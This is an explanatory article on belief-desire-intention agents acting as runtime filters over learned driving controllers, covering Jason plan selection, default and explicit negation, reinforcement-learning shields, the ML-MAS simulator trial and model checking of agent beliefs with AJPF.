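# BDI plan selection as a runtime filter on learned controllers, and what it guarantees when perception is learned

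## BDI agents, learned controllers and the path from sensor data to beliefs

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a computer program that stores explicit statements about its surroundings, called beliefs, and pursues goals by selecting from a library of plans that a programmer wrote in advance. Engineers have used such agents to control simulated satellites, simulated vehicle convoys and robot arms. In these systems, the agent makes the high-level decisions and separate control software moves the hardware. A BDI agent can also supervise a learned controller, a trained model that outputs low-level actions such as steering and braking. The agent then works as a runtime filter that can block or replace an action the controller proposes while the vehicle is moving. Its plans are short enough to read, and a verification tool can prove which plan it will choose in given circumstances. But that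 choice depends on the agent's beliefs, which may come from a second trained model.

In a BDI agent, beliefs, desires and intentions are data structures, and using these terms does not imply that the agent has an inner life. A belief is a statement that the agent currently treats as true, whether or not it is, and is stored in the belief base. A desire, or goal, is a state of affairs to bring about. An intention is a goal that the agent is pursuing with a plan it has selected.

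The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in 1987 that intentions have their own role in human planning and cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires. In the summary of his account by de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan (2020), in *BDI Agent Architectures*, a person first decides which of several conflicting desires to act on and then looks for a means, in practice often a ready-made recipe. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, turned this into an engineering argument about air traffic. A system that sequences landings receives wind readings from only some aircraft at some places, so it has to store a picture of the wind (beliefs). It also needs information about what it is meant to achieve (desires), though in principle it could generate its objectives whenever it needs them instead of storing them. Recomputing the whole sequence at every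 change of wind takes minutes in which the aircraft keep flying, but following a sequence blindly to the end risks its going out of date. The system therefore stores its chosen course (intentions) and reconsiders it only when something significant happens. In a footnote that bears directly on learned perception, Rao and Georgeff distinguish belief from knowledge because the stored statements describe only the likely state of the world and depend on assumptions, for instance about the accuracy of sensors, that sometimes fail in practice.

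### Plans and the reasoning cycle

AgentSpeak, a BDI language that Rao presented in 1996, gives every plan the same written form:

```
trigger : context <- actions
```

A plan's trigger is an event, usually the addition of a belief (`+b`), the deletion of one (`-b`) or the arrival of a new goal (`+!g`). The context is a condition on beliefs that must hold before the agent may select the plan. The actions are the steps to carry out, some of which may be goals that need their own plans. *Automating Belief Revision for AgentSpeak* (Alechina, Bordini and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a Mars rover with a plan that begins `+green_patch(Rock) : not battery_charge(low)`. When the rover comes to believe that a rock has a green patch, and does not believe that its battery is low, it looks up the rock's location, drives there and examines it.

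Now take a vehicle that a learned controller is driving towards a pedestrian crossing. A detector watches the road and can report `person_ahead`; a map and a position sensor supply `near_crossing`. The agent above the controller has three plans:

```
+person_ahead  : near_crossing    <- brake.
+near_crossing : person_ahead     <- brake.
+near_crossing : not person_ahead <- follow_controller.
```

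The first plan brakes if a person appears when the vehicle is already near the crossing. Without the second plan, the agent could detect a person correctly and still drive on. If the detector reports the person early, the event `+person_ahead` occurs while `near_crossing` is still absent, so the first plan's context fails. The belief then persists without producing a new event to trigger that plan again.

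De Silva and colleagues reduce the agent's operation to a four-step loop: collect events, update beliefs, select plans and execute a step of an intention. In his University of Liverpool lectures, *The Jason Interpreter*, Williams describes the loop in more detail for Jason, a widely used AgentSpeak interpreter. Suppose the vehicle is already near the crossing when someone steps out.

At the start of each cycle, the perception system gives the agent a list of percepts, which are symbolic statements. This time the list contains `person_ahead`. Jason adds every percept that is missing from the belief base and removes every perceived belief that is no longer on the list. Each change generates an event, so adding `person_ahead` puts the event `+person_ahead` in a queue. Jason takes one event from the queue per cycle, by default the oldest, so a braking event can wait behind less urgent ones unless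 the programmer replaces the selection rule.

When `+person_ahead` reaches the front of the queue, Jason retrieves the relevant plans, which are those whose trigger matches the event. It then checks each plan's context against the belief base and keeps the applicable plans, which are those whose context holds. Only one plan is applicable here. If there were several, Jason would take the first by default, so the order in which a programmer writes the plans can determine what the vehicle does. The selected plan becomes an intention, and Jason executes one step of one intention before the cycle starts again. The only step in this plan is `brake`. If the event were a new goal with no applicable plan, Jason would generate a failure event, which the programmer can write another plan to handle. How long an agent should keep an intention is a separate design choice.

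Jason's default belief update treats each list of percepts as complete. If the detector misses the person in a single frame and the agent reads its percepts at that moment, Jason deletes `person_ahead` and generates `-person_ahead`. A natural fourth plan, `-person_ahead : near_crossing <- follow_controller`, would then send the vehicle forward again.

Belief revision in the logicians' stricter sense does not repair this. It means changing a set of beliefs as little as possible to keep it consistent when new information arrives. Jason leaves consistency to the programmer, but Alechina and colleagues showed how to add an efficient revision algorithm to it. Such an algorithm can detect that the belief base contains both a statement and its denial, and drop one of them. It cannot detect that a real pedestrian is missing from the belief base, because the omission creates no contradiction.

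### From sensor data to percepts

Sensors produce numbers and images many times a second, but BDI languages work with discrete statements, so something has to translate between them. *Declarative Abstractions for Agent Based Hybrid Control Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues) describes an architecture for satellites in which a separate component, the abstraction engine, does this. The control system stores a satellite's position as real numbers, whereas the agent may need to know only whether the satellite is within reasonable bounds of where it should be. The agent's commands also have to be translated for the control system. *Agent-based Autonomous Systems and Abstraction Engines* (Dennis, Aitken and colleagues, 2016) describes a later system for LEGO robots in which the agent's command to turn right becomes two motor commands, one wheel back and the other forward.

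The simplest translation is a hand-written threshold, which the LEGO robots used to turn sensor readings into beliefs such as `obstacle`. Suppose a vehicle's sensor measures the distance to the nearest object as d̂ when the true distance is d, and a rule issues `obstacle_ahead` whenever d̂ < 20 metres. If the manufacturer guarantees that |d̂ − d| ≤ 0.5 metres, then any object closer than 19.5 metres must produce the percept. The engineer has derived a link between the world and the agent's beliefs from the sensor's error bound. The link holds only as long as the guarantee does, and mud on the sensor will invalidate it, but the engineer can state what the link depends on.

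No such rule exists for `person_ahead`, because no instrument measures whether an object is a person. A distance sensor responds to a pedestrian and a litter bin alike. The software instead uses a neural network that takes an image x and returns a score f(x) between 0 and 1. The software issues `person_ahead` when the score reaches a cut-off, say 0.5. The network learned the connection between this score and people on the road from training examples, and nothing in the construction of f guarantees that every image containing a person will reach the cut-off. Engineers can measure how often test images of people fall below it, but this gives a frequency for images of that kind, whereas the distance sensor gave a bound.

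The cut-off also discards information, since scores of 0.51 and 0.99 produce the same percept. Jason lets a programmer attach annotations to a belief, and Alechina and colleagues give the example of a green patch that the rover believes in with certainty 0.9. But an annotation affects a plan only if the plan refers to it. In the Jason tutorial, a plan that responds to `happy(bob)` also fires when the belief is annotated with another agent, Alice, as its source. Likewise, a braking plan that mentions only `person_ahead` would fire whatever confidence the annotation recorded.

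### Learned controllers and learned perception

Learned perception uses a trained model to turn sensor data into percepts, and a system may have it without a learned controller, or the reverse. Two systems that Dennis, Aitken and colleagues built show where each would go. In their simulated convoy, the agent switches between two control systems that keep the vehicles apart. One uses distance sensors and radio messages from the lead vehicle, and the other uses only the sensors. Replacing both control systems with trained models would make the controller learned, while the agent's percepts would still come from distance readings and communication checks. Their robot arm sorts waste, and the difficult part is recognising what is on the tray. A computer vision system identifies the objects, the abstraction engine passes on their types but not their locations, and the agent decides what to compost,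 recycle or send to landfill. Using a trained recogniser as the vision system would make perception learned without changing the arm's control software.

The vehicle at the crossing has both a learned controller and a learned detector, and either can fail without the other. If the controller proposes to accelerate towards a pedestrian whom the detector has reported, the agent believes the pedestrian is there and follows a plan to brake. If the detector misses the pedestrian, the agent still follows its plans correctly but lets the controller accelerate. A controller that maps camera images straight to steering commands also extracts some information about the scene, but the agent cannot use it because the controller passes it no percepts.

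Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, recommend that robots in nuclear waste stores use a BDI agent for executive decisions and neural networks only for narrower functions, such as classifying camera images. This keeps the decisions open to inspection, but it also makes them depend directly on a network's output. Few systems of this kind have been published. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, surveyed 98 papers and listed only eight under sensing. They found no framework for connecting modern learned sensing to established platforms such as Jason. They regard turning network outputs into reliable beliefs as an open problem, because networks can be overconfident as well as wrong.

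### Absent beliefs and explicit denials

The third crossing plan lets the controller proceed if `not person_ahead` holds. In Jason and similar languages this is default negation, or negation as failure, which means the test succeeds whenever the agent cannot find `person_ahead` in its belief base or derive it, even if nothing has established that the road is clear. The rule suits a database that lists everything relevant. The online textbook ArtInt gives the example of electrical switches, where omitting a switch's position means that the switch is down, and states that an agent reasoning this way must assume its knowledge is complete. That assumption does not hold for a camera facing into low sun, which can miss a person.

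Jason also has explicit negation, which logicians call strong negation, written `~`. The statement `~person_ahead` is itself a belief that nobody is there, and some component has to add it to the belief base. Williams's *AgentSpeak and Jason* sets out the four possible tests, which for the crossing are as follows.

| Stored in the belief base | `person_ahead` | `~person_ahead` | `not person_ahead` | `not ~person_ahead` |
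|---|---|---|---|---|
| `person_ahead` | succeeds | fails | fails | succeeds |
| `~person_ahead` | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| neither | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| both | succeeds | succeeds | fails | fails |

The third row is the dangerous case because, when the agent stores neither belief, `not person_ahead` succeeds and the vehicle proceeds, exactly as it would after a positive report that the road was clear. The Mars rover has the same weakness. If its battery gauge stops reporting, `not battery_charge(low)` succeeds and the rover sets off. A programmer can test for the third row directly with `not p & not ~p`, which the Jason FAQ suggests as a way to check whether the agent is uncertain about p. The fourth row can also occur, because Jason does not prevent an agent from holding contradictory beliefs.

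A more cautious version of the third plan would read `+near_crossing : ~person_ahead <- follow_controller`, with a companion plan that brakes on `not ~person_ahead`. The vehicle now stops when the detector reports nothing. This causes needless stops, and it requires the perception layer to report absence explicitly, because a detector that lists only the objects it finds will never issue `~person_ahead`. Someone must decide what counts as evidence of absence, perhaps a score below 0.1 on an image that has passed a quality check. The rewritten plans protect against a detector that has crashed or gives an inconclusive score, but not against one that gives a real pedestrian a score of 0.02, since the agent then holds the explicit but false belief `~person_ahead`.

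### Always and eventually

Model checking is an automatic method that explores every state a program can reach and tests whether a stated property holds. Engineers write such properties in temporal logic, where "always φ" (□φ) means that φ is true at every moment of a run and "eventually φ" (◇φ) means that φ is true now or at some later moment. For the crossing, with B standing for "the agent believes", one might ask for

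□((B person_ahead ∧ B near_crossing) → ◇ brake),

which requires that whenever the agent holds both beliefs, it brakes at that moment or later.

The layer between sensors and agent makes such a check manageable. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) describes an architecture in which every perception passes through the abstraction engine, so the outside world can affect the agent's beliefs only through the discrete statements the engine shares with it. A checker therefore has to consider only the possible combinations of those statements. If `person_ahead` and `near_crossing` can each be present or absent, there are four combinations, however many images the camera could produce. The properties being checked are then also about beliefs. Luckcuck and colleagues give the example that a robot will eventually believe that it has reached its goal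 location. A robot that stops three metres short because its position estimate is wrong can still satisfy that property.

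## How plan selection overrides or permits a learned controller's actions

A BDI agent above a learned controller can replace the controller's proposed action when one of the agent's plans applies, let a proposed action through only when a plan permits it, or choose which of several learned controllers runs. All three approaches can use the same beliefs and similar plans. They differ most when no plan applies, which will happen often because nobody can write a plan for every situation on a road.

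### Overriding the controller

In the first arrangement, the controller's commands go to the motors by default and the agent replaces a command when a plan applies. One plan is enough for the crossing:

```
+!frame(F) : person_ahead & near_crossing <- brake.
```

Here the software gives the agent a new goal, `frame(F)`, for every camera frame F, so Jason checks the context at each frame. If the detector reports a person before the vehicle is near the crossing, the vehicle still brakes once it gets near. While the agent holds both beliefs, the vehicle brakes even if the controller proposes to accelerate.

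If either belief is missing, no plan applies and the vehicle accelerates. This happens whether the road is empty, the detector has missed a pedestrian, or a fallen tree is blocking the crossing and no plan mentions trees. Bosello's *Integrating BDI and Reinforcement Learning* describes an earlier system, BDI-FALCON, with the same default. When its agent has no plan for a situation, a learned module supplies the steps, and if they succeed the system stores them as a new plan.

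### Permitting the controller's actions

In the second arrangement, no command reaches the motors without permission. Each proposal arrives at the agent as a goal, and a plan has to pass it on:

```
+!propose(accelerate) : ~near_crossing                 <- pass_on(accelerate).
+!propose(accelerate) : near_crossing & ~person_ahead  <- pass_on(accelerate).
+!propose(brake)      : true                           <- pass_on(brake).
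-!propose(Action)     : true                           <- brake.
```

Near the crossing, the agent passes on a command to accelerate only if it holds the explicit belief that nobody is there. If the detector has reported a person, or has reported nothing, neither of the first two plans applies. The resulting failure event triggers the last plan, and the vehicle brakes.

Without that last plan, the vehicle would be in a stuck state, where the filter permits no action. A car at 50 km/h travels almost 14 metres every second even if no new command arrives, so a filter that blocks by default also needs a default action. Like the cautious crossing plan described earlier, this default action causes needless stops.

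This filter can still let the agent accelerate toward a fallen tree. The detector correctly reports `~person_ahead`, so the second plan's context holds and the agent passes on the command to accelerate. The filter blocks proposals that no plan permits, but a plan can permit a dangerous action if its author did not think of the danger.

### Choosing which learned skill runs

In the third arrangement, the agent selects a skill rather than examining individual commands. The skill might be a controller trained for open roads, another trained to creep over crossings, or a hand-written emergency stop. It controls the vehicle until the agent selects another. If no plan applies, the current skill stays in control, which is harmless if the vehicle is already stopped but dangerous if the open-road controller is approaching an occupied crossing.

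Several plans may also apply at once. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Dennis describes an agent with two plans, one to stop if it believes there is an obstacle and one to follow a path if it believes there is one. The agent sends its choice to a separate control system. When it holds both beliefs, both plans apply. If the programmer has prioritised them wrongly, the robot follows the path towards the obstacle. Dennis reports that formal verification of agents typically uncovers errors of this kind.

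Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, combines skill selection with a filter on individual actions, although the system is not a BDI agent. A simulated robot has to carry a package over a narrow bridge from which people sometimes fall into the water. A symbolic reasoning unit can interrupt the delivery and start a separately trained rescue skill, and the filter can prevent the robot from pushing anyone off the bridge. The unit learns its rules from corrections, so until it has learned that a person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue, the robot continues its delivery.

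Jason-RL, the framework that Bosello applied to driving, puts learned skills inside the plan library. A programmer writes some plans in full and leaves the agent to fill in the bodies of others through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The agent selects both kinds in the same way. In a simulation of a one-tenth-scale racing car, hand-written plans chose the direction at an intersection, and a learned plan steered using LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. A learned plan's context limits when it can run, but a reader cannot tell from the plan what the car will do once the plan starts.

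### How a shield differs from a set of plans

Research on reinforcement learning has produced another runtime filter, the shield. Engineers compute a shield from a model of the system and a safety requirement. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, use a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states, the actions available in each and the probability of every resulting state. The safety requirement might be that the vehicle does not hit anyone within the next h steps. The risk of taking action a in state s is then

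risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, h − 1),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′. V(s′, h − 1) is the probability of a collision in the remaining steps if the vehicle takes the best available actions from then on. The shield treats an action as safe if its risk does not exceed a threshold chosen by the user.

Suppose the vehicle is close to an occupied crossing. Accelerating has a 0.4 probability of leading to a state where the chance of a collision is 0.5 even with the best later actions, and a 0.6 probability of leading to a state where that chance is 0.05. The risk of accelerating is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.23. If braking has a risk of 0.01 and the threshold is 0.05, only braking counts as safe.

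A pre-shield gives the controller a set of safe actions to choose from, so it works only with a controller that can restrict its choice to that set. A post-shield replaces the controller's proposed action if it is unsafe. The user decides how to pick the replacement, which may be a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action that the controller rates highest. If the vehicle is already so close to a hazard that every action exceeds the risk threshold, Pranger and Könighofer's pre-shield allows the least risky one. This ensures that the controller always has an action available, but the vehicle no longer stays within the chosen risk limit.

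An overriding BDI agent occupies the same position as a post-shield, but its rules are written by hand, while a shield's are computed from a model that includes how the vehicle moves. If that model is accurate, the shield looks ahead and rejects acceleration while there is still room to stop. A BDI plan brakes at whatever distance its author wrote down. However, Pranger and Könighofer describe building the shield's model as demanding work that requires expertise many reinforcement learning practitioners lack. Plans are easier to read and change, and an agent can use them to pursue a goal over many steps, such as backing out of a traffic jam, waiting, and trying again. The shield described here checks one proposed action at a time and does not pursue a goal.

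Both filters depend on perception. Users of Pranger and Könighofer's shield must supply a function that maps each observation to a state of the model. If the function maps an occupied crossing to an empty one, the shield looks up the risks for an empty crossing. Some shields account for uncertain perception, and a BDI agent can too.

The two approaches can be combined. In *Failure Handling in BDI Plans via Runtime Enforcement*, Ferrando and Cardoso (2023) attach monitors, which they call safety shields, to individual BDI plans. Each monitor is generated from a logical formula, with no model of the vehicle's motion. An ordinary plan context refers only to beliefs, and Jason checks it once, before the plan starts. The monitor keeps checking throughout the plan and any sub-plans, and its formula can refer to actions and the order of events. If the next command would violate the formula, the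 monitor stops it and the agent tries another plan for the same goal, skipping those that have already failed.

At the crossing, such a monitor could catch a pedestrian whom the detector first reports after a plan to drive across has started. The plan's context would not help, because Jason has already checked it by then. *Reliable Intention Selection in BDI Agents with Recovery Shields* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2025) describes a later version that suspends the intention instead of abandoning it, and resumes it when a stated recovery condition holds. Ferrando and Cardoso tested this version on a personal assistant, without a learned controller.

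### What any filter needs

A filter can stop a dangerous command only if the command has to pass through it. An architecture can give the agent complete information without routing commands through it. In the design for nuclear robots by Luckcuck and colleagues, components may communicate directly to avoid bottlenecks, as long as the BDI agent receives the same information at the same time. The agent can then explain afterwards what happened, but it receives its copy of a motor command too late to block the command.

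The filter also has to respond in time. At 20 decisions a second, it has 50 milliseconds for each, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 0.7 metres. Jason handles one event per cycle, so the car can travel several metres while a short queue of events is processed. Late sensor data cause a similar problem, because the filter is then checking actions against a situation that has already changed. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) developed shields that allow for delayed observations, and used driving simulators to test shields meant to prevent collisions with other road users.

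Finally, the replacement action has to be safe when the filter uses it. Braking is usually safe, but it may cause a collision if a lorry is close behind. A shield can compare the risks of braking and continuing if its model includes the lorry. To take the lorry into account, a BDI agent needs a belief about it and a plan that uses that belief.

### ML-MAS: a BDI agent above two driving models

In 2023, a trial put a BDI agent above complete learned driving models. Al Shukairi and Cardoso (2023), in *ML-MAS*, connected a Jason agent to CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban driving, and left the driving models themselves unaltered. A program called the orchestrator sits between the simulator, the driving model and the agent. For each frame it works as follows:

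1. If an earlier command from the agent is still set to repeat, the orchestrator sends it again and consults neither the agent nor the driving model.
2. Otherwise, it gives the sensor data to the driving model and receives a proposed command.
3. It reduces the sensor data to the few items that the agent uses. If these do not trigger any plan, it sends the driving model's command.
4. If they do trigger a plan, the agent checks the plan's context. If the context holds, the agent's command replaces the model's. If it does not, the agent returns `noaction` and the model's command goes through.

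This is the overriding arrangement, so the driving model acts whenever no plan applies. The orchestrator also relies on the driving model alone when a frame has no data for the agent. A failure in the agent's own sensing could therefore remove the filter without stopping the car.

The agent's beliefs come mainly from LiDAR geometry. The sensor returns more than 50,000 points at a time. The orchestrator discards those outside a box that extends 8 metres ahead, 5 metres behind and 4 metres to each side, sorts the rest into six directions, and keeps the two nearest in each. The agent receives these 12 points, along with the vehicle's speed and the driving model's proposed command. The simulator itself supplies the position and colour of any traffic light within 15 metres ahead.

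Al Shukairi and Cardoso wrote seven plans after watching where various driving models failed on training routes. Three brake to avoid collisions, one for an obstacle close to the vehicle's path, one for an obstacle moving towards that path from further to the side, and one for an obstacle approaching from the front. A fourth moves the car forward, if there is room, when another vehicle comes too close from behind. The fifth starts the car when a light has turned green and the model has not moved it, and the sixth keeps the car's speed low as it leaves an intersection. The seventh applies when the model has been stuck for 60 frames, or three seconds of simulated time. It tries manoeuvres such as reversing, turning and going forward, then waits to give the model a chance to take over again.

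Some of the agent's plans move a car that the model has stopped, so the agent does more than veto dangerous actions. If the model has correctly stopped for a pedestrian who is still outside the agent's 4-metre limit to the side, the green-light plan could override that decision and move the car.

The plan for close obstacles reads as follows when divided into its parts.

| Part of the plan | Meaning |
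|---|---|
| `+!frame(F)` | The trigger is a new goal, which the agent receives for each frame F. |
| `f(F,X,_,_,MinY)` | The agent believes that there is an obstacle in front in this frame. X is a distance ahead and MinY a distance to the side. |
| `MinY < 2.0 & X < 4.5` | The obstacle is less than 2 metres to the side and less than 4.5 metres ahead. |
| `info(F,Sp) & Sp > 0.5` | The vehicle is moving, with speed Sp above 0.5. |
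| `control(2,0.0,0.0,1.0,false,false,(Sp*3))` | Apply no throttle, steer straight and brake fully, for a number of frames equal to three times the speed. The initial 2 labels the plan in the records. |

At a speed reading of 10, the brake command repeats for 30 frames, or 1.5 seconds. This gives the car time to stop, but holding an action for several frames carries risks. Once the car has stopped, Sp is no longer above 0.5, so the plan's context fails even if the pedestrian is still in front. Unless another plan applies, the driving model then regains control and may start moving the car again. If it does, the plan brakes again as soon as the speed passes 0.5.

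The distances in the plans also limit how fast the car can safely go, which a shield's model would have made explicit. The plan for obstacles in front covers the first 7.9 metres, which Al Shukairi and Cardoso consider enough to brake in time. A car braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, needs about that distance to stop from 40 km/h, and 12 metres from 50 km/h.

### What the ML-MAS trial measured

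Al Shukairi and Cardoso tested the driving model LAV, first alone and then with the agent, on the 36 routes of the Longest6 benchmark, which cover six simulated towns. Adding the agent reduced collisions from 0.394 to 0.12 per kilometre. Most of the improvement was in collisions with other vehicles, which fell from 0.247 to 0.044. Collisions with pedestrians and fixed objects together fell by about half, from 0.147 to 0.076. Driving off the road increased slightly, by 0.01 per kilometre, which they attribute to manoeuvres such as reversing and turning away from obstacles.

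The agent supplied only 8.1% of the actions. The plan for close obstacles accounted for 2.4% and the traffic-jam plan for 0.3%, yet the traffic-jam plan improved the overall driving score the most. LAV on its own sometimes got stuck until the simulator ended the route, which never happened with the agent in place.

The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by an infraction score. The infraction score starts at 1 and is multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian or 0.7 for running a red light. A car that completes its route but runs one red light and hits one pedestrian scores 100 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 35. A filter that gets a stationary car moving can therefore raise its driving score without making it safer.

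This may explain the results with a second driving model, TransFuser. The agent raised its driving score from 44.8 to 48.4 and its route completion from 85.9% to 98.2%, but its infraction score worsened from 51.0% to 48.9%. Because infractions accumulate along a route, a car that drives further may score lower without being more dangerous per kilometre. Al Shukairi and Cardoso give no collision rate for TransFuser that would show whether this happened. They wrote most of the plans after watching LAV, and suggest that new plans could improve TransFuser's results. A set of plans may therefore need adjusting for each controller it supervises.

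The trial shows that a few readable rules can prevent many of a learned controller's collisions when the rules receive good information. It does not test the filter under learned perception, because no neural network produced the agent's beliefs about its surroundings. A single LiDAR frame could contain obstacles on one side and miss those on the other, so the agent kept up to four earlier frames. But the simulator supplied the traffic-light colours directly, and the agent never had to recognise a pedestrian in an image.

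Al Shukairi and Cardoso did not formally verify the agent because they chose to concentrate on driving behaviour. They also did not test response time. The simulator counts frames and waits for each answer, so a slow agent is not penalised. They state that real-world use would require further experiments on speed.

### Related systems up to 2026

A search for trials from 2025 and 2026 found none that placed a verified BDI agent above a learned controller and used a neural network to supply the agent's beliefs. Earlier work had some of these elements. In *Hybrid Verification Technique for Decision-Making of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Al-Nuaimi, Wibowo and colleagues (2021) used one model checker to examine a BDI agent's rules before operation and another to estimate how likely each available manoeuvre was to succeed while the vehicle was running. They tested the agent in a car park, both in simulation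 and on an experimental vehicle. The agent received information from cameras and LiDAR, but a conventional control system followed the planned path, so there was no learned controller to filter.

The closest recent BDI system uses learned percepts but does not control a vehicle. In *An ML-BDI Reasoner to Support Crime Investigation in Digital Forensics* (Deconto, Teixeira and colleagues, 2026), a trained classifier uses a smart building's sensor data to estimate whether a room was occupied and by how many people. A Jason agent accepts the estimate when the classifier's confidence is high. Otherwise, it uses hand-written plans to make its own estimate, or gives no answer. After some sensor readings were deliberately removed, the agent intervened about 210 times per run and gave the right answer in roughly 75% of those cases. Some interventions were unnecessary. In one run, the agent's interventions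 gave 199 right answers, but the classifier had made only 133 errors, so the classifier had already been right in at least 66 of those cases. The agent also accepts wrong estimates when the classifier is confident in them.

Other recent projects use symbolic rules without placing a BDI filter over the controller. In *Together Is Better!* (2025), Parmiggiani, Ferrando and Mascardi use a BDI agent's knowledge to guide reinforcement learning during training, after which the learner needs no BDI plans to choose its actions. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning* (2026) builds logical rules into a learned driving planner. The planner scored 50.24 on the Bench2Drive benchmark, against 44.54 for SparseDrive, an existing planner. The rules influence the path the planner generates, but no separate component can reject the path afterwards.

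*LEAP* (2026) is closer to the permitting arrangement. Neural networks process a robot's camera images, and a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, states beliefs about the scene and describes a family of possible actions. A solver looks for suitable commands, and the robot executes only those that a verifier has approved. If none passes, the system identifies the beliefs and requirements responsible, and the language model can gather more observations or revise its beliefs but cannot change the goal. The verifier checks commands against the stated beliefs, so if the stated position of a cup is off by ten centimetres, it can approve a movement that knocks the cup over.

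## What model checking proves about a BDI agent's choices

Even a few short plans can leave a gap that their author did not foresee, like the one that the crossing agent's second braking plan closes. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, by Dennis, Fisher, Lincoln, Lisitsa and Veres, presents a method that searches for such gaps automatically. The method proves what an agent chooses given its beliefs, but the proof does not cover the road, the vehicle or the camera.

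### Replacing facts with beliefs

Safety requirements usually concern facts. In temporal logic, the requirement that nothing bad ever happens is

□¬bad.

To prove this for a car, a model checker would need a model of the car's surroundings, including everything that other road users might do. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues avoid this by inserting the belief operator B:

□B ¬bad.

They read this as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". In the same way, ◇good (something good eventually happens) becomes ◇B good.

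The formula is slightly stronger than their reading of it. It requires the agent to believe at every moment that nothing bad is happening, whereas an agent with no beliefs about danger at all would satisfy the reading. The difference matters when a detector fails silently. In practice, the properties they check are more specific and usually link a belief to a choice. For a cruise-control agent, they proved

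□(A accelerate → B safe),

which means that whenever the agent accelerates, it believes that it is a safe distance from the car in front.

The full property language has five operators for the agent and its surroundings.

| Operator | When it is true |
|---|---|
| B f | The statement f follows from the agent's beliefs. |
| G f | The agent has f as a goal. |
| I f | The agent has f as a goal and has selected a plan for it. |
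| A f | The last action that changed the environment was f, and this agent took it. |
| P f | The environment in which the program is running supplies f as a percept. |

Engineers combine these with "and", "or", "not" and the temporal operators. *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues, 2017) lists one more operator, ID, for an action the agent intends to take. The belief operator accepts only simple statements, so an engineer cannot write B ¬bad and has to name the absence of danger separately, for example as `safe`.

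During a check, the environment is a small test program, and the operator P refers to the percepts that program issues. P person_ahead means that the program has issued the percept, and no formula in the language can refer to an actual person on the road.

### How AJPF explores the agent's choices

The checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), works on agents written in Gwendolen, a BDI language based on Jason. Gwendolen's interpreter is a Java program, and AJPF runs it on a modified Java virtual machine that can save a state and return to it later. AJPF therefore checks the agent program itself instead of a simplified model of it. Luckcuck and colleagues point out that this is the same code the agent runs in operation, and that the check does not slow the agent down because it takes place beforehand.

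The engineer first lists every percept the agent could receive, which is possible because all percepts come through the abstraction engine. The engineer then writes a test program that replaces the sensors and the world. Whenever the agent requests percepts, the test program chooses a set at random. An ordinary run would use only that set, but AJPF explores the runs that follow from every possible choice. If it finds a run that violates the property, it returns that run as a counterexample.

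Suppose the programmer of the crossing agent had left out the second braking plan. With two percepts, there are four possible sets at each request, and AJPF would eventually try this sequence:

1. The agent receives no percepts.
2. It receives `person_ahead`. The first plan does not apply because the agent does not believe `near_crossing`.
3. It receives `person_ahead` and `near_crossing`. The new event is `+near_crossing`, and the only plan with that trigger requires `not person_ahead`, so no plan applies.

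If the percepts then stay the same, no further event occurs and the agent never brakes. The counterexample shows the programmer which situation needs another plan.

Model checking takes much longer as percepts are added, because n percepts that can each be present or absent produce 2ⁿ possible sets at every request. The cruise-control agent has four percepts: `safe`, `at_speed_limit`, `driver_brakes` and `driver_accelerates`. Dennis reports that AJPF needed 4,906 states and 32 minutes to prove one property of this agent with all 16 sets allowed. Ruling out the cases in which the driver presses both pedals, or accelerates when it is unsafe, cut this to 1,677 states and about 8 minutes.

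Such exclusions can also hide faults, because the proof depends on the assumption that whatever the engineer excludes from the test never happens. The original cruise control could override a driver who tried to accelerate in an unsafe situation. When Dennis and her colleagues removed that ability, the agent violated the property in the unrestricted test but still passed the restricted one.

### A satellite taking its place in a formation

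In one case study by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, a satellite in low Earth orbit has to take the middle position in a line of satellites. Its agent uses other software to calculate a route, directs the control system to follow it, and then holds position. The satellite has thrusters on three axes, each with two fuel lines, so the agent can switch lines if one breaks.

The first check assumed that the thrusters never fail and that no messages arrive from outside. It also used two explicit assumptions about the rest of the system:

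- whenever the agent requests a route, it eventually believes that it has one;
- whenever the agent orders the satellite to follow the route, it eventually believes that it is in position.

Given these assumptions, AJPF proved ◇B maintaining(middle), which means the agent eventually believes it is holding the middle position. Further checks included the possibility of thruster failure.

| Thrusters that may fail | What AJPF proved | States | Time |
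|---|---|---|---|
| none | The agent eventually believes it is holding the middle position. | 33 | 10 s |
| any of the three | It eventually believes this, or it believes a thruster is broken. | 16,609 | 1 h 19 min |
| one | It eventually believes it is holding the middle position, provided that switching fuel lines works and the fault never forces it to abort. | 2,890 | 7 min |

They ran these checks on an early-2010s laptop, so the times would be shorter today. They could not complete the last check for all three thrusters because the search became too large. To keep the searches manageable, they assumed that reasoning takes no time, so the percepts change only when the agent acts.

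All three results are about what the agent believes. To show that the satellite really is in the middle, someone has to prove separately that

B maintaining(middle) → in_position(middle),

which depends on the satellite's sensors.

### The programming errors it finds

The satellite agent had already passed tests on a physical rig and in simulations with inserted hardware faults, but AJPF revealed that it had no plans for a report of a broken thruster that arrived after it had aborted the manoeuvre, or for a thruster that broke again after a repair. In a 2013 article, Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe a related fault. If a satellite received an order to move elsewhere while it was recovering from drifting off its path, the agent could try to go to two places at once.

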